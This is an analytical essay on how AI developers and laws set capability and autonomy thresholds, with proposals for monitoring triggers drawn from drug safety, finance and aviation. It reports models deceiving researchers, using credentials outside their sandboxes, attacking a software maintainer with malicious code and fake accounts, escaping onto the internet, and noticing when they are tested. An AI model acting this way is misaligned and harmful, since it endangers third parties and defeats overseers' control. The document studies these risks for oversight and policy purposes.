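Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out each company's own rules for severe risks. They rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company says it will assess a model further or add safeguards. The thresholds closest to autonomy concern AI that does AI research. The table divides these thresholds into the five parts of a trigger and also lists when a new assessment takes place.

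| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator | The pace of AI progress, and whether models could replace research staff | How far AI speeds up the company's own research | How far AI speeds up or automates AI research |
| Baseline | The expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI | OpenAI's researchers and pace of progress in 2024 | Historical rates of AI progress |
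| Trigger threshold | Twice the baseline pace, plausibly because of AI; or models that could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | Substantially faster progress, or automation of any Google AI research team's work at comparable cost |
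| New assessment | Every three to six months, and on releasing a significantly more capable model | Before releasing a frontier model, and after significant changes to how it is deployed | Regular early-warning tests |
| Review and consequences | A published risk analysis, planned security and monitoring work, and outside review of any heavily redacted report | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: sufficient safeguards during development too | A safety case before broad deployment |
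| Reviewer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, and company leaders decide | An internal governance body |

This section uses Google's September 2025 wording for its baseline and thresholds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, reports that the April 2026 revision merged the categories for AI research and misalignment, and calls the new section on governance thin. Google DeepMind (2025) has also added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. According to ConductAtlas, a service that follows changes in company terms, an internal body must approve a safety case before Google can deploy a model broadly.

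OpenAI's framework treats one route to Critical, a superhuman AI researcher, as a leading indicator and the other, the fivefold speed-up, as a lagging one. If the speed-up had to last three months, OpenAI would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that OpenAI alone judges whether it has done so. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks and for deliberate underperformance, but none tested it for self-improvement.

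OpenAI also has a research category for long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. This category has no High or Critical level. The Decoder explains that research categories cover risks that OpenAI doesn't yet understand or can't yet test well, including autonomous replication, in which a model copies and sustains itself.

A significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model can still prompt a new assessment under the framework if it makes the previous one out of date. A new feature that gave an old model more freedom might qualify. Someone at OpenAI would have to judge whether the change was significant, because the framework sets no numerical threshold for it.

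### The autonomy checkpoint that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once had a rule much closer to a screening threshold. Its first policy, in 2023, tied stronger safeguards to a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" for autonomous capabilities. Reaching it would prompt more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not require the safeguards themselves. Anthropic described the checkpoint's test as a set of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

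The policy then also required Anthropic to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (which accounts for both computing power and more efficient methods) or after six months of improvements to a trained model. The interval had previously been three months, which the company said favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic had once finished a round of tests three days late.

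Version 3.0 replaced this system in February 2026, and the current version lists no autonomy checkpoint. Anthropic says earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it hasn't set any for automated research.

Two other provisions come close. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act autonomously and covertly well enough to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. Unlike a test score, this threshold depends on a system's role and access as well as its ability, so the same model could cross it if given wider access. The policy also requires Risk Reports to cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The way Anthropic uses a model can therefore bring it under review, but the policy doesn't say how much research counts as large-scale.

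The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

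### A doubling that is hard to measure

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress, which the policy defines as two years' progress in one. In November 2026 the company declared that it had crossed this threshold. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, giving a ninefold increase overall. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase in a single year.

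A doubling counts only if automation, rather than more staff or computing, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. Under the July wording, progress at a steady overall rate doesn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

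Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, read the private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In the policy's example, that would mean about a 76-fold increase in a year instead of 81-fold.

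No available method can measure such a small difference. METR also made a wider assessment of Anthropic's research, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR found that capabilities were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Applying that range to the policy's example gives an increase of between 17-fold and 729-fold.

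Experts read the evidence differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by 15 July. Both judgements can be right because they concern different dates.

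The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers.

Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus on 10 November. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on the overall rate of progress of its whole research effort and on what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". A day earlier, the company had assessed only its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that it did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment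 uncertain.

Using forecasts lets Anthropic act before the acceleration shows up in test results. It also makes the decision harder to check, because the amendment doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

### What followed the crossing

The policy's plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and records of all critical AI-development activity. AI would search these records for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Anthropic also planned to make its internal attempts to break its safeguards more effective than those of outside participants in its reward programmes. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a version of this goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, as complete on 6 October, a month before the declared crossing of the threshold.

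The crossing also requires Anthropic to get outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a model over the threshold. The reviewer must receive a nearly unredacted copy and can publish its disagreements. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Under the policy, the next report is due by mid-February 2027 at the latest.

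Anthropic went beyond these plans on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

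Amodei presented the 14-day wait as an experiment, and the policy doesn't require it. Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is far too short to make a difference. Amodei himself proposes 60 to 90 days for a future law.

### What the laws count

The laws cover developers based on how much computation they use to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law.

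| Law | Trigger | What follows | Who must act | Does it apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Computing: more than 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | The developer, supervised by the Commission's AI Office | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Capability: risk tiers that the developer defines | Further assessment and safeguards | The developer | For companies that have signed |
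| EU | Incident: serious harm | A report without undue delay; under the code, within 2 to 15 days | The developer | Since August 2025 |
| California | Computing: more than 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue for most duties | A public safety framework and a report with each new frontier model | The developer | Since January 2026 |
| California | Capability: thresholds in the developer's own framework | The steps that the framework promises | The developer | Since January 2026 |
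| California | Incident: a "critical safety incident" | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer, reporting to the state's emergency services office | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Computing and capability: much as in California | A public safety framework that the developer must follow | The developer, overseen by a state office | Due from January 2027 |
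| New York | Incident: much as in California | A report within 72 hours | The developer | Due from January 2027 |

None of these triggers uses a normal level of autonomy as its baseline. A computing threshold is easy to check, but it misses any rise in autonomy that comes from changes to the product rather than the model.

The European rules leave the most room for an autonomy trigger. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, and the AI Act requires it to consider the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Under the code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, developers should run lighter tests between full assessments, at trigger points they choose. The code's examples include elapsed time, training stages, user access and "affordances" (the tools and access a model has). A developer could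 therefore make an increase in a model's permissions a trigger point, but the code doesn't require this.

The code also requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of human control, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for it. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the framework in May that the document explains how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code, and that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

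The laws mostly let developers set their own capability thresholds. GovAI notes that company policies served as a foundation for the laws in all three places. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use and follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the state doesn't set the thresholds. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

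Some duties follow a schedule. Large developers in California must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The summaries could reveal a rise in these models' autonomy before any release, if the company had looked for one.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes stronger legislation, including testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. These proposals are not yet binding.

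### Measurements without a threshold

The best-known public measure of what AI can do alone is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, since the formula gives 1/2 when t equals h.

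METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks, leaving too few hard ones to show where it would start to fail. Developers have since released much stronger models. Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own tests. By August 2026, its best task-based evaluations of research ability had stopped distinguishing between strong models, according to a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

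The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent works unattended. A model might finish a 14-hour job in one hour, or fail it after ten minutes. A 50% success rate is too low for most work that nobody checks. Tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring are also easier than many real jobs.

No one is required to act when a model reaches a particular time horizon. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own estimate of the model's time horizon as background evidence on the model's abilities. The closest thing to such a requirement was Anthropic's old checkpoint, which used tasks of two to eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had passed that range by the time the company rewrote its policy.

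There is no threshold for data from real use either. Anthropic has reported that the longest Claude Code runs last more than 45 minutes, and OpenAI has reported figures for daily Codex use, both in research publications. Neither company's safety policy specifies what should happen if those figures double.

### Three reviews in 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and the model was meant to work better without human help than its predecessor (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, it disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved it. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t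 Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The developer reviewed GPT-6.1 Astra because it planned to release the model, and it based its decision on the test results. The model failed the company's standard for alignment, but the reports don't give a pass mark. It failed because of how it behaved, whereas the published levels in the *Preparedness Framework* concern what a model is able to do. The case is good evidence that a developer will stop a release over unauthorised actions, but outsiders can't tell from it how many such actions are too many.

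Anthropic has published numbers for a similar behaviour. It counted how often a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment) used credentials or files from outside. Help Net Security reported the results in November.

| Model | Scenarios in which the model went outside the sandbox |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

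The drop from 39% is far too large to be chance in any reasonably sized test. The gap between the last two models is probably chance, because in 1,000 scenarios the rates would amount to 33 and 31 cases, and counts of that size commonly vary by about six. These figures could serve as an indicator with a baseline, although Mythos 5.2 more often said it suspected it was being tested than other recent Claude models did.

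A new model, Mythos 5.2, again prompted the review, which Anthropic carried out before release. The company made an overall judgement that the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model was low. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets no sandbox rate at which the company must investigate or delay a release.

The third review began with an incident in July, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

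The institute replayed the scenario and published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

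A single serious event was enough to start both inquiries, as it is for the EMA's designated medical events. Anthropic's policy, however, has no comparable list of incidents that must start a review.

The laws list incidents, but most of their definitions require serious harm. California also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July incident appears to fall outside that definition, because the model deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer, and nobody was hurt.

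Even a listed level can be disputed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this didn't count as Critical under OpenAI's framework, the company needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the definition might require a more severe kind of software flaw. In a separate announcement about newer results, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. With that wording, a company can treat a threshold as crossed while the evidence is still uncertain.

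## How could these methods set a threshold for AI autonomy?

Several groups have borrowed from older industries to design monitoring for AI. They mostly took institutions and procedures, such as reporting databases and outside inspections, and left others to decide which measured value should trigger a review.

### What existing proposals borrow

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan of the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, makes the broadest comparison, covering nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In these industries, regulators usually define an acceptable level of risk, and companies must prove they stay within it. American nuclear operators, for example, must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. In a mature system, both the triggering condition and the resulting action are fully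 defined. Behrens and Özcan found that both were "loosely defined" in the AI companies' policies of late 2024, and that nothing in those policies matched the continuous monitoring of products already in use. They don't propose any numbers for AI.

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) applies five practices from drug safety to AI in healthcare: evaluation after approval, case reports, shared data standards, tests of causation, and publication of known adverse events. Each case report would include the system's version and the sequence of events that led to the error. The tests of causation are the most original part. A drug assessor checks whether symptoms return when the patient takes the drug again. Similarly, an AI investigator can rerun the system under the same conditions, then remove one component at a time to find which was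 responsible. If an agent had deleted a file without being asked, this could show whether the cause was the model, a new tool or a looser permission. But none of the five practices specifies how many reports should start an investigation, or who must carry it out.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the nonprofit SaferAI, comes closer to a complete trigger. It pairs each "key risk indicator" with a "key control indicator", which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a threshold too. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test requires a set level of security, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Each risk has a named owner. Applying this to autonomy would require estimating how much an extra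 hour of unattended work adds to the chance of harm, and Campos and colleagues concede that such links are still hard to establish.

Developers' own indicators often lack a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a policy that called for measuring a model's accuracy on public biology tests but did not specify what accuracy would be a concern.

*Beyond Training* (2026) draws on finance, drug surveillance and aviation, though its financial example is the monitoring of suspicious payments rather than the credit gap. Finance contributes the practice of recalibrating thresholds instead of fixing them in law, drug safety contributes reporting systems run by a regulator, and aviation contributes the separation of investigators from both operators and regulators. The paper warns that none of the three fits AI exactly. It mainly catalogues twenty mechanisms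 for monitoring and controlling AI in use and rates how ready each one is, so it covers how to collect readings more than which levels should trigger action.

The readings have to continue after release. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act relies largely on information companies supply before a product reaches the market, which may miss how agents behave and change in use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) advises choosing a detection method based on the costs of false alarms and late detection. An AI developer would still have to estimate those costs.

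### A fixed limit and a trend rule

An invented example shows how much depends on the kind of rule. Suppose the median time that an agent works unattended is 10 minutes in its first release, then 14, 20 and 28 minutes in the next three. Growth by a roughly constant percentage forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so an analyst can fit this trend:

ln(minutes) = a + b × release number

In the best fit, b is about 0.345, so the trend grows by about 41% per release (e^0.345 ≈ 1.41). It predicts about 40 minutes for the fifth release. One possible rule requires a review when the median passes 30 minutes. Another requires one when the median is at least 25% above the trend, or about 50 minutes for the fifth release. The table applies both rules to two possible readings.

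| Median in the fifth release | Compared with the first release | Fixed limit of 30 minutes | 25% above trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 minutes | 4 times as long | Alarm | No alarm |
| 56 minutes | 5.6 times as long | Alarm | Alarm |

The trend rule gives no alarm at 40 minutes, although unattended time has quadrupled, because the time rose at the rate expected from earlier releases. The rule detects only changes in that rate. Detecting a sudden jump is useful because it suggests a cause that somebody could find, such as a new default setting.

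The fixed limit shows whether the product has reached a level that its safeguards weren't designed for. If the developer assumed that users check on the agent every half hour, a typical run of 40 minutes breaks that assumption, even if the increase was predictable.

Neither rule can replace the other. Suppose the times for a second invented product are a quarter as long as the first product's, and its median jumps from 7 minutes to 14. The trend rule gives an alarm because the trend predicts only about 10 minutes, but 14 is still well below the fixed limit of 30. A developer could use both rules and record which one gave the alarm, because the reviewer would start with different questions for each.

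The trend also has to stay fixed as new releases arrive. If the fifth release measured 56 minutes and the analyst added it to the data, the prediction for the sixth would rise from 56 minutes to about 74, and the alarm level from 70 minutes to about 92. A sixth release at 80 minutes would then not trigger a review. A long credit boom can similarly raise the trend used to detect the next one.

Even a frozen trend becomes very permissive, because 41% growth per release counts as normal. By the tenth release, the trend predicts 3.7 hours of unattended work, and the rule gives no alarm below about 4.6 hours. A single fixed limit of 30 minutes would give the reviewer new information only once, because every release after the first to pass it would also be over the limit. Several fixed levels would work better. With levels at 30, 60 and 120 minutes, a product that kept exactly to the trend would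 cross a new level at the fifth, seventh and ninth releases.

### How the rules would have worked on Claude Code

Anthropic's published figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, allow a rough check. The median turn moved between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Fifty-five seconds is 22% above the usual 45, so a 25% margin would only just have covered ordinary variation. Someone choosing a margin for a real product should first measure how much the indicator varies when nothing important has changed, as airlines do when they try out a rule on ordinary flights.

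No limit measured in minutes would have triggered an alarm on that median, but a 30-minute limit on the 99.9th percentile of turn length would have triggered one in autumn 2025. A trend rule probably wouldn't have, since the growth was smooth. A real trigger would therefore need separate limits for typical turns and for the longest ones.

The review might well have found nothing wrong, because people had good reason to step in less often. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

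Anthropic can measure these times only because Claude Code is its own product. When customers build agents on its models, the company sees individual requests and cannot reliably group them into sessions. Customers would have to report how long those agents work unattended.

### What incident reports add

How long an agent worked doesn't show what it did while nobody was watching. A third rule could use disproportionality, comparing the share of one release's incident reports that are about unrequested actions with the same share for other releases. The counts in this example are also invented.

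| | Reports of unrequested actions | All reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth release | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| First four releases | 120 | 4,000 | 3% |

The reporting odds ratio is about 2.1, and the lower end of its 95% interval is about 1.5. This would trigger an alarm under the European drug screen's rules for ratios and counts. The alarm could occur even if the median were 40 minutes, which is not unusual under the trend rule, or had not risen at all.

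The rule fails if all releases worsen together. Suppose the developer loosens the default permissions for every release still in use, and unrequested actions rise from 3% to 6% of new reports for each one. Among reports that arrive after the change, the ratio is 1, even though the share involving unrequested actions has doubled.

As a remedy, drug regulators have tested comparing reports on a product with earlier reports on the same product. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* describes a trial of this method on EudraVigilance. The method detected 8 of 13 past safety concerns, including every manufacturing defect in the test, from a rise in reports of harm alone. It did worse on medication errors, and 13 cases are too few to show how well it would work in general. An AI developer could likewise track reports of unrequested actions per million sessions from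 month to month.

Knowing the number of sessions would also allow a more direct comparison between releases. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the system's users. The test runs as reports arrive and corrects for testing many groups. On vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that first revealed the problem.

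The same arithmetic could apply to releases, though that extension is an inference. Suppose the fifth release handles 20% of sessions but accounts for 35% of the reports about unrequested actions. Its share of reports is 35/20, or 1.75, times its share of sessions. Its users may be quicker to complain, and the reports alone can't confirm whether they are. If they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per incident as the average user, the true rate of incidents is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average. If they might file twice as many, the minimum falls to about 0.9, and the reports no longer show that the release is worse.

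These methods only work if each report states which release was involved and whether the user had asked for the action. Existing public collections weren't designed to record this information. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four of them and finds that only the AI Incident Database has fields covering autonomy, and those are optional. It proposes a registry that requires details of the agent's behaviour.

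A larger flow of reports would create new problems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could report on other agents, but recognises that such a system would need to filter out floods of spurious reports. Comparing every release on every kind of complaint would also produce alarms by chance, and *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) warns that the usual ratios can inflate the share of false discoveries. People may also hesitate to report their own mistakes in supervising an agent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation as one way to encourage them.

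### A specimen trigger

The table combines these rules into one trigger for the invented product. Each element has a precedent in drug safety, finance or aviation, but the combination is an inference that nobody has tested. The numbers are illustrative. Meeting the trigger would prompt a review, not automatically decide how much autonomy the product has.

| Element | Specimen | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
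| Indicator | Median unattended working time for each release, with the share of incident reports about unrequested actions as a second measure | Flight data monitoring for the first, EudraVigilance for the second |
| Baseline | The first four releases and the trend through them, frozen until the recalibration date | The credit gap, as a warning: its trend absorbed past booms |
| Graded levels | Level 1 from 30 minutes, level 2 from 60, level 3 from 120; one level higher if the time is 25% above trend or the reports show disproportionality | The severity scale for flight data, and the two thresholds in the Basel buffer guide |
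| Events always reviewed | Destroying live data, using credentials from outside the task, creating a false identity, or evading monitoring | The EMA's designated medical events |
| Reviewer | A named safety manager outside the product team, with authority to restore approval steps or narrow permissions | Airline safety managers, and the controllers near Washington who lacked the power to move a route |
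| Deadline | 3 working days to begin on a listed event or level 3; 15 days to validate any other alarm; 60 days to decide | EU drug safety rules for 3 and 60 days, and EASA's flight data standards for 15 |
| Published reasons | A public statement after every review, including those that change nothing | Quarterly decisions on the countercyclical capital buffer |
| Recalibration | Every 12 months, on a date set in advance | The EMA's advice to retest a screen as its database changes |

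A review is due whenever a release reaches a higher level than the previous release, or when the trend rule, the reports or a listed event triggers an alarm. A fifth release at 40 minutes would be at level 1, and the safety manager would have 15 days to check the figure and find out what had changed. A fifth release at 56 minutes would still be below the 60-minute mark, but it would be far enough above the trend to reach level 2, which should prompt a closer look at individual sessions.

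"Release" has to include product changes, such as the October update that turned auto mode on by default in Claude Science (Anthropic, 2026), as well as new models. The developer should also compare users with similar experience, so that many new users joining at once doesn't hide a rise in autonomy among established users.

Writing down the baseline matters for AI because a developer free to switch baselines could pick the one that made the increase in risk look smallest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often judge the extra risk from a model against a baseline, but that they choose different baselines.

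Listing specific events helps catch incidents that barely affect an average. For example, an agent that deletes a company's production database in nine seconds hardly changes the median working time. The list should stay short, though, or the safety manager will spend too much time on minor cases and take longer to handle serious ones.

Choosing the reviewer is harder inside a company than it looks in the table. Campos and colleagues separate the managers who own a risk from the executive who challenges their decisions, and *Beyond Training* recommends investigators from outside the company. An easier safeguard would be to adapt the drug regulators' rule that an expert who declines to pursue a signal must explain why in writing. The safety manager would have to give written reasons to a second person, ideally one who reports to the board, before closing a review without action.

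Publishing those reasons lets outsiders check them. The experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) thought that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that companies should report when they exceed them. They also warned that a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below its threshold. For this trigger, the statement would need to include the reading, the level and how the company measured unattended time. Otherwise, a company could lower the median without changing the product by redefining "unattended" to exclude any run in which the user had the window open.

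The fixed recalibration date also makes it harder to raise the 30-minute level just after a release has crossed it. Some revision will still be necessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants at the 2025 AI Action Summit wanted regular reassessment of thresholds, including those for autonomy, and acknowledged that any threshold contains a value judgement about how safe is safe enough. At each recalibration the developer should run the new rule on all the old releases, as airlines do when they change a flight data rule, and publish both sets of results. If nearly every level 1 review in the first year had found nothing, the 30-minute level could go up. If serious incidents had come from releases below 30 minutes, either the level should come down or working time was the wrong thing to measure.

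## Where do the three analogies fail for AI?

Drug regulators, financial authorities and airlines could rely on facts that don't hold for an AI agent. For example, a drug keeps the same composition for years, and an aircraft can't tell an inspection from an ordinary flight. Some of the differences only require adjusting a borrowed method, but others remove the evidence that made people trust it.

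### No past cases to score a threshold against

The European Medicines Agency could run its drug screen on old data and count how many of 405 known reactions it would have found first. Nobody can do this for AI autonomy, because there is no agreed list of products that became harmfully autonomous over several releases. A developer can work out how often a proposed threshold would have triggered an alarm, but not its sensitivity or positive predictive value, since both depend on knowing which products really became harmfully autonomous.

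Near misses are one substitute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs during the UK AI Security Institute's July test. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures of such incidents.

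In the July runs, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against discounting the runs for that reason, partly because the model's justifications for the belief were invalid. Even so, nobody can determine from nine bad runs with internet access on and safeguards off how long an agent may safely work alone in ordinary use.

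Experts can also set a limit without any past failures, as airlines do for taxi speed, but they have to choose the number before they see the measurement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic didn't do this for one of its biology thresholds. Graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce certain work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the new model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it.

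The most promising substitute is to create the problem on purpose. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. Kaplan first compared two samples from the same unchanged model and found zero difference, as expected. The test then reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. A single score averaged over all the questions would have missed the change because it was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour.

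A developer could apply the same idea to autonomy by loosening an agent's permissions by a known amount and checking whether this triggers an alert. This extension is an inference, and the test would only measure sensitivity to the changes someone thought to make.

The lack of past cases weakens the financial precedent most, because the only justification for the Basel values of 2 and 10 points is the few dozen crises behind them. The drug screen's lower bound of 1 has a meaning that doesn't depend on past cases, and a taxi limit can be based on how the aircraft handles.

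### A product that keeps changing

Drug regulators can wait for a fifth report because people keep taking the same drug, but an AI release may be replaced before then. If a fault produced one report every 20 days, five reports would take 100 days. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after 69 days, when there would have been only three reports.

Adding up reports across releases would help if the releases were alike, but a product can change a great deal while keeping its name. Kaplan points to a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

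OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports a similar problem in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model arrived. Updates to OpenAI's standing instructions for the model may explain part of this variation. A developer that measures these rates only at each release will miss some of the changes.

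A model's behavior also depends on its settings. One of Kaplan's models could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the medical advice in its training was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A baseline measured with one setting can therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves for a customer who uses another.

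Airlines partly solve this problem by rerunning a revised rule on data from old flights and recording what changed. A developer can do the same with a fixed set of tasks, running it on a schedule and at each release, and recording the model, tools, permissions and settings each time. This works for tests but not for a method that needs years of reports on one unchanging product, so the problem weakens the drug analogy most.

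### Many copies with the same faults

A million people who take a drug have a million different bodies. A million sessions with an AI agent may all run on one model. If observations are correlated, they carry less information than their number suggests. For n observations that all have the same correlation ρ (rho) with one another, the equivalent number of independent ones is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

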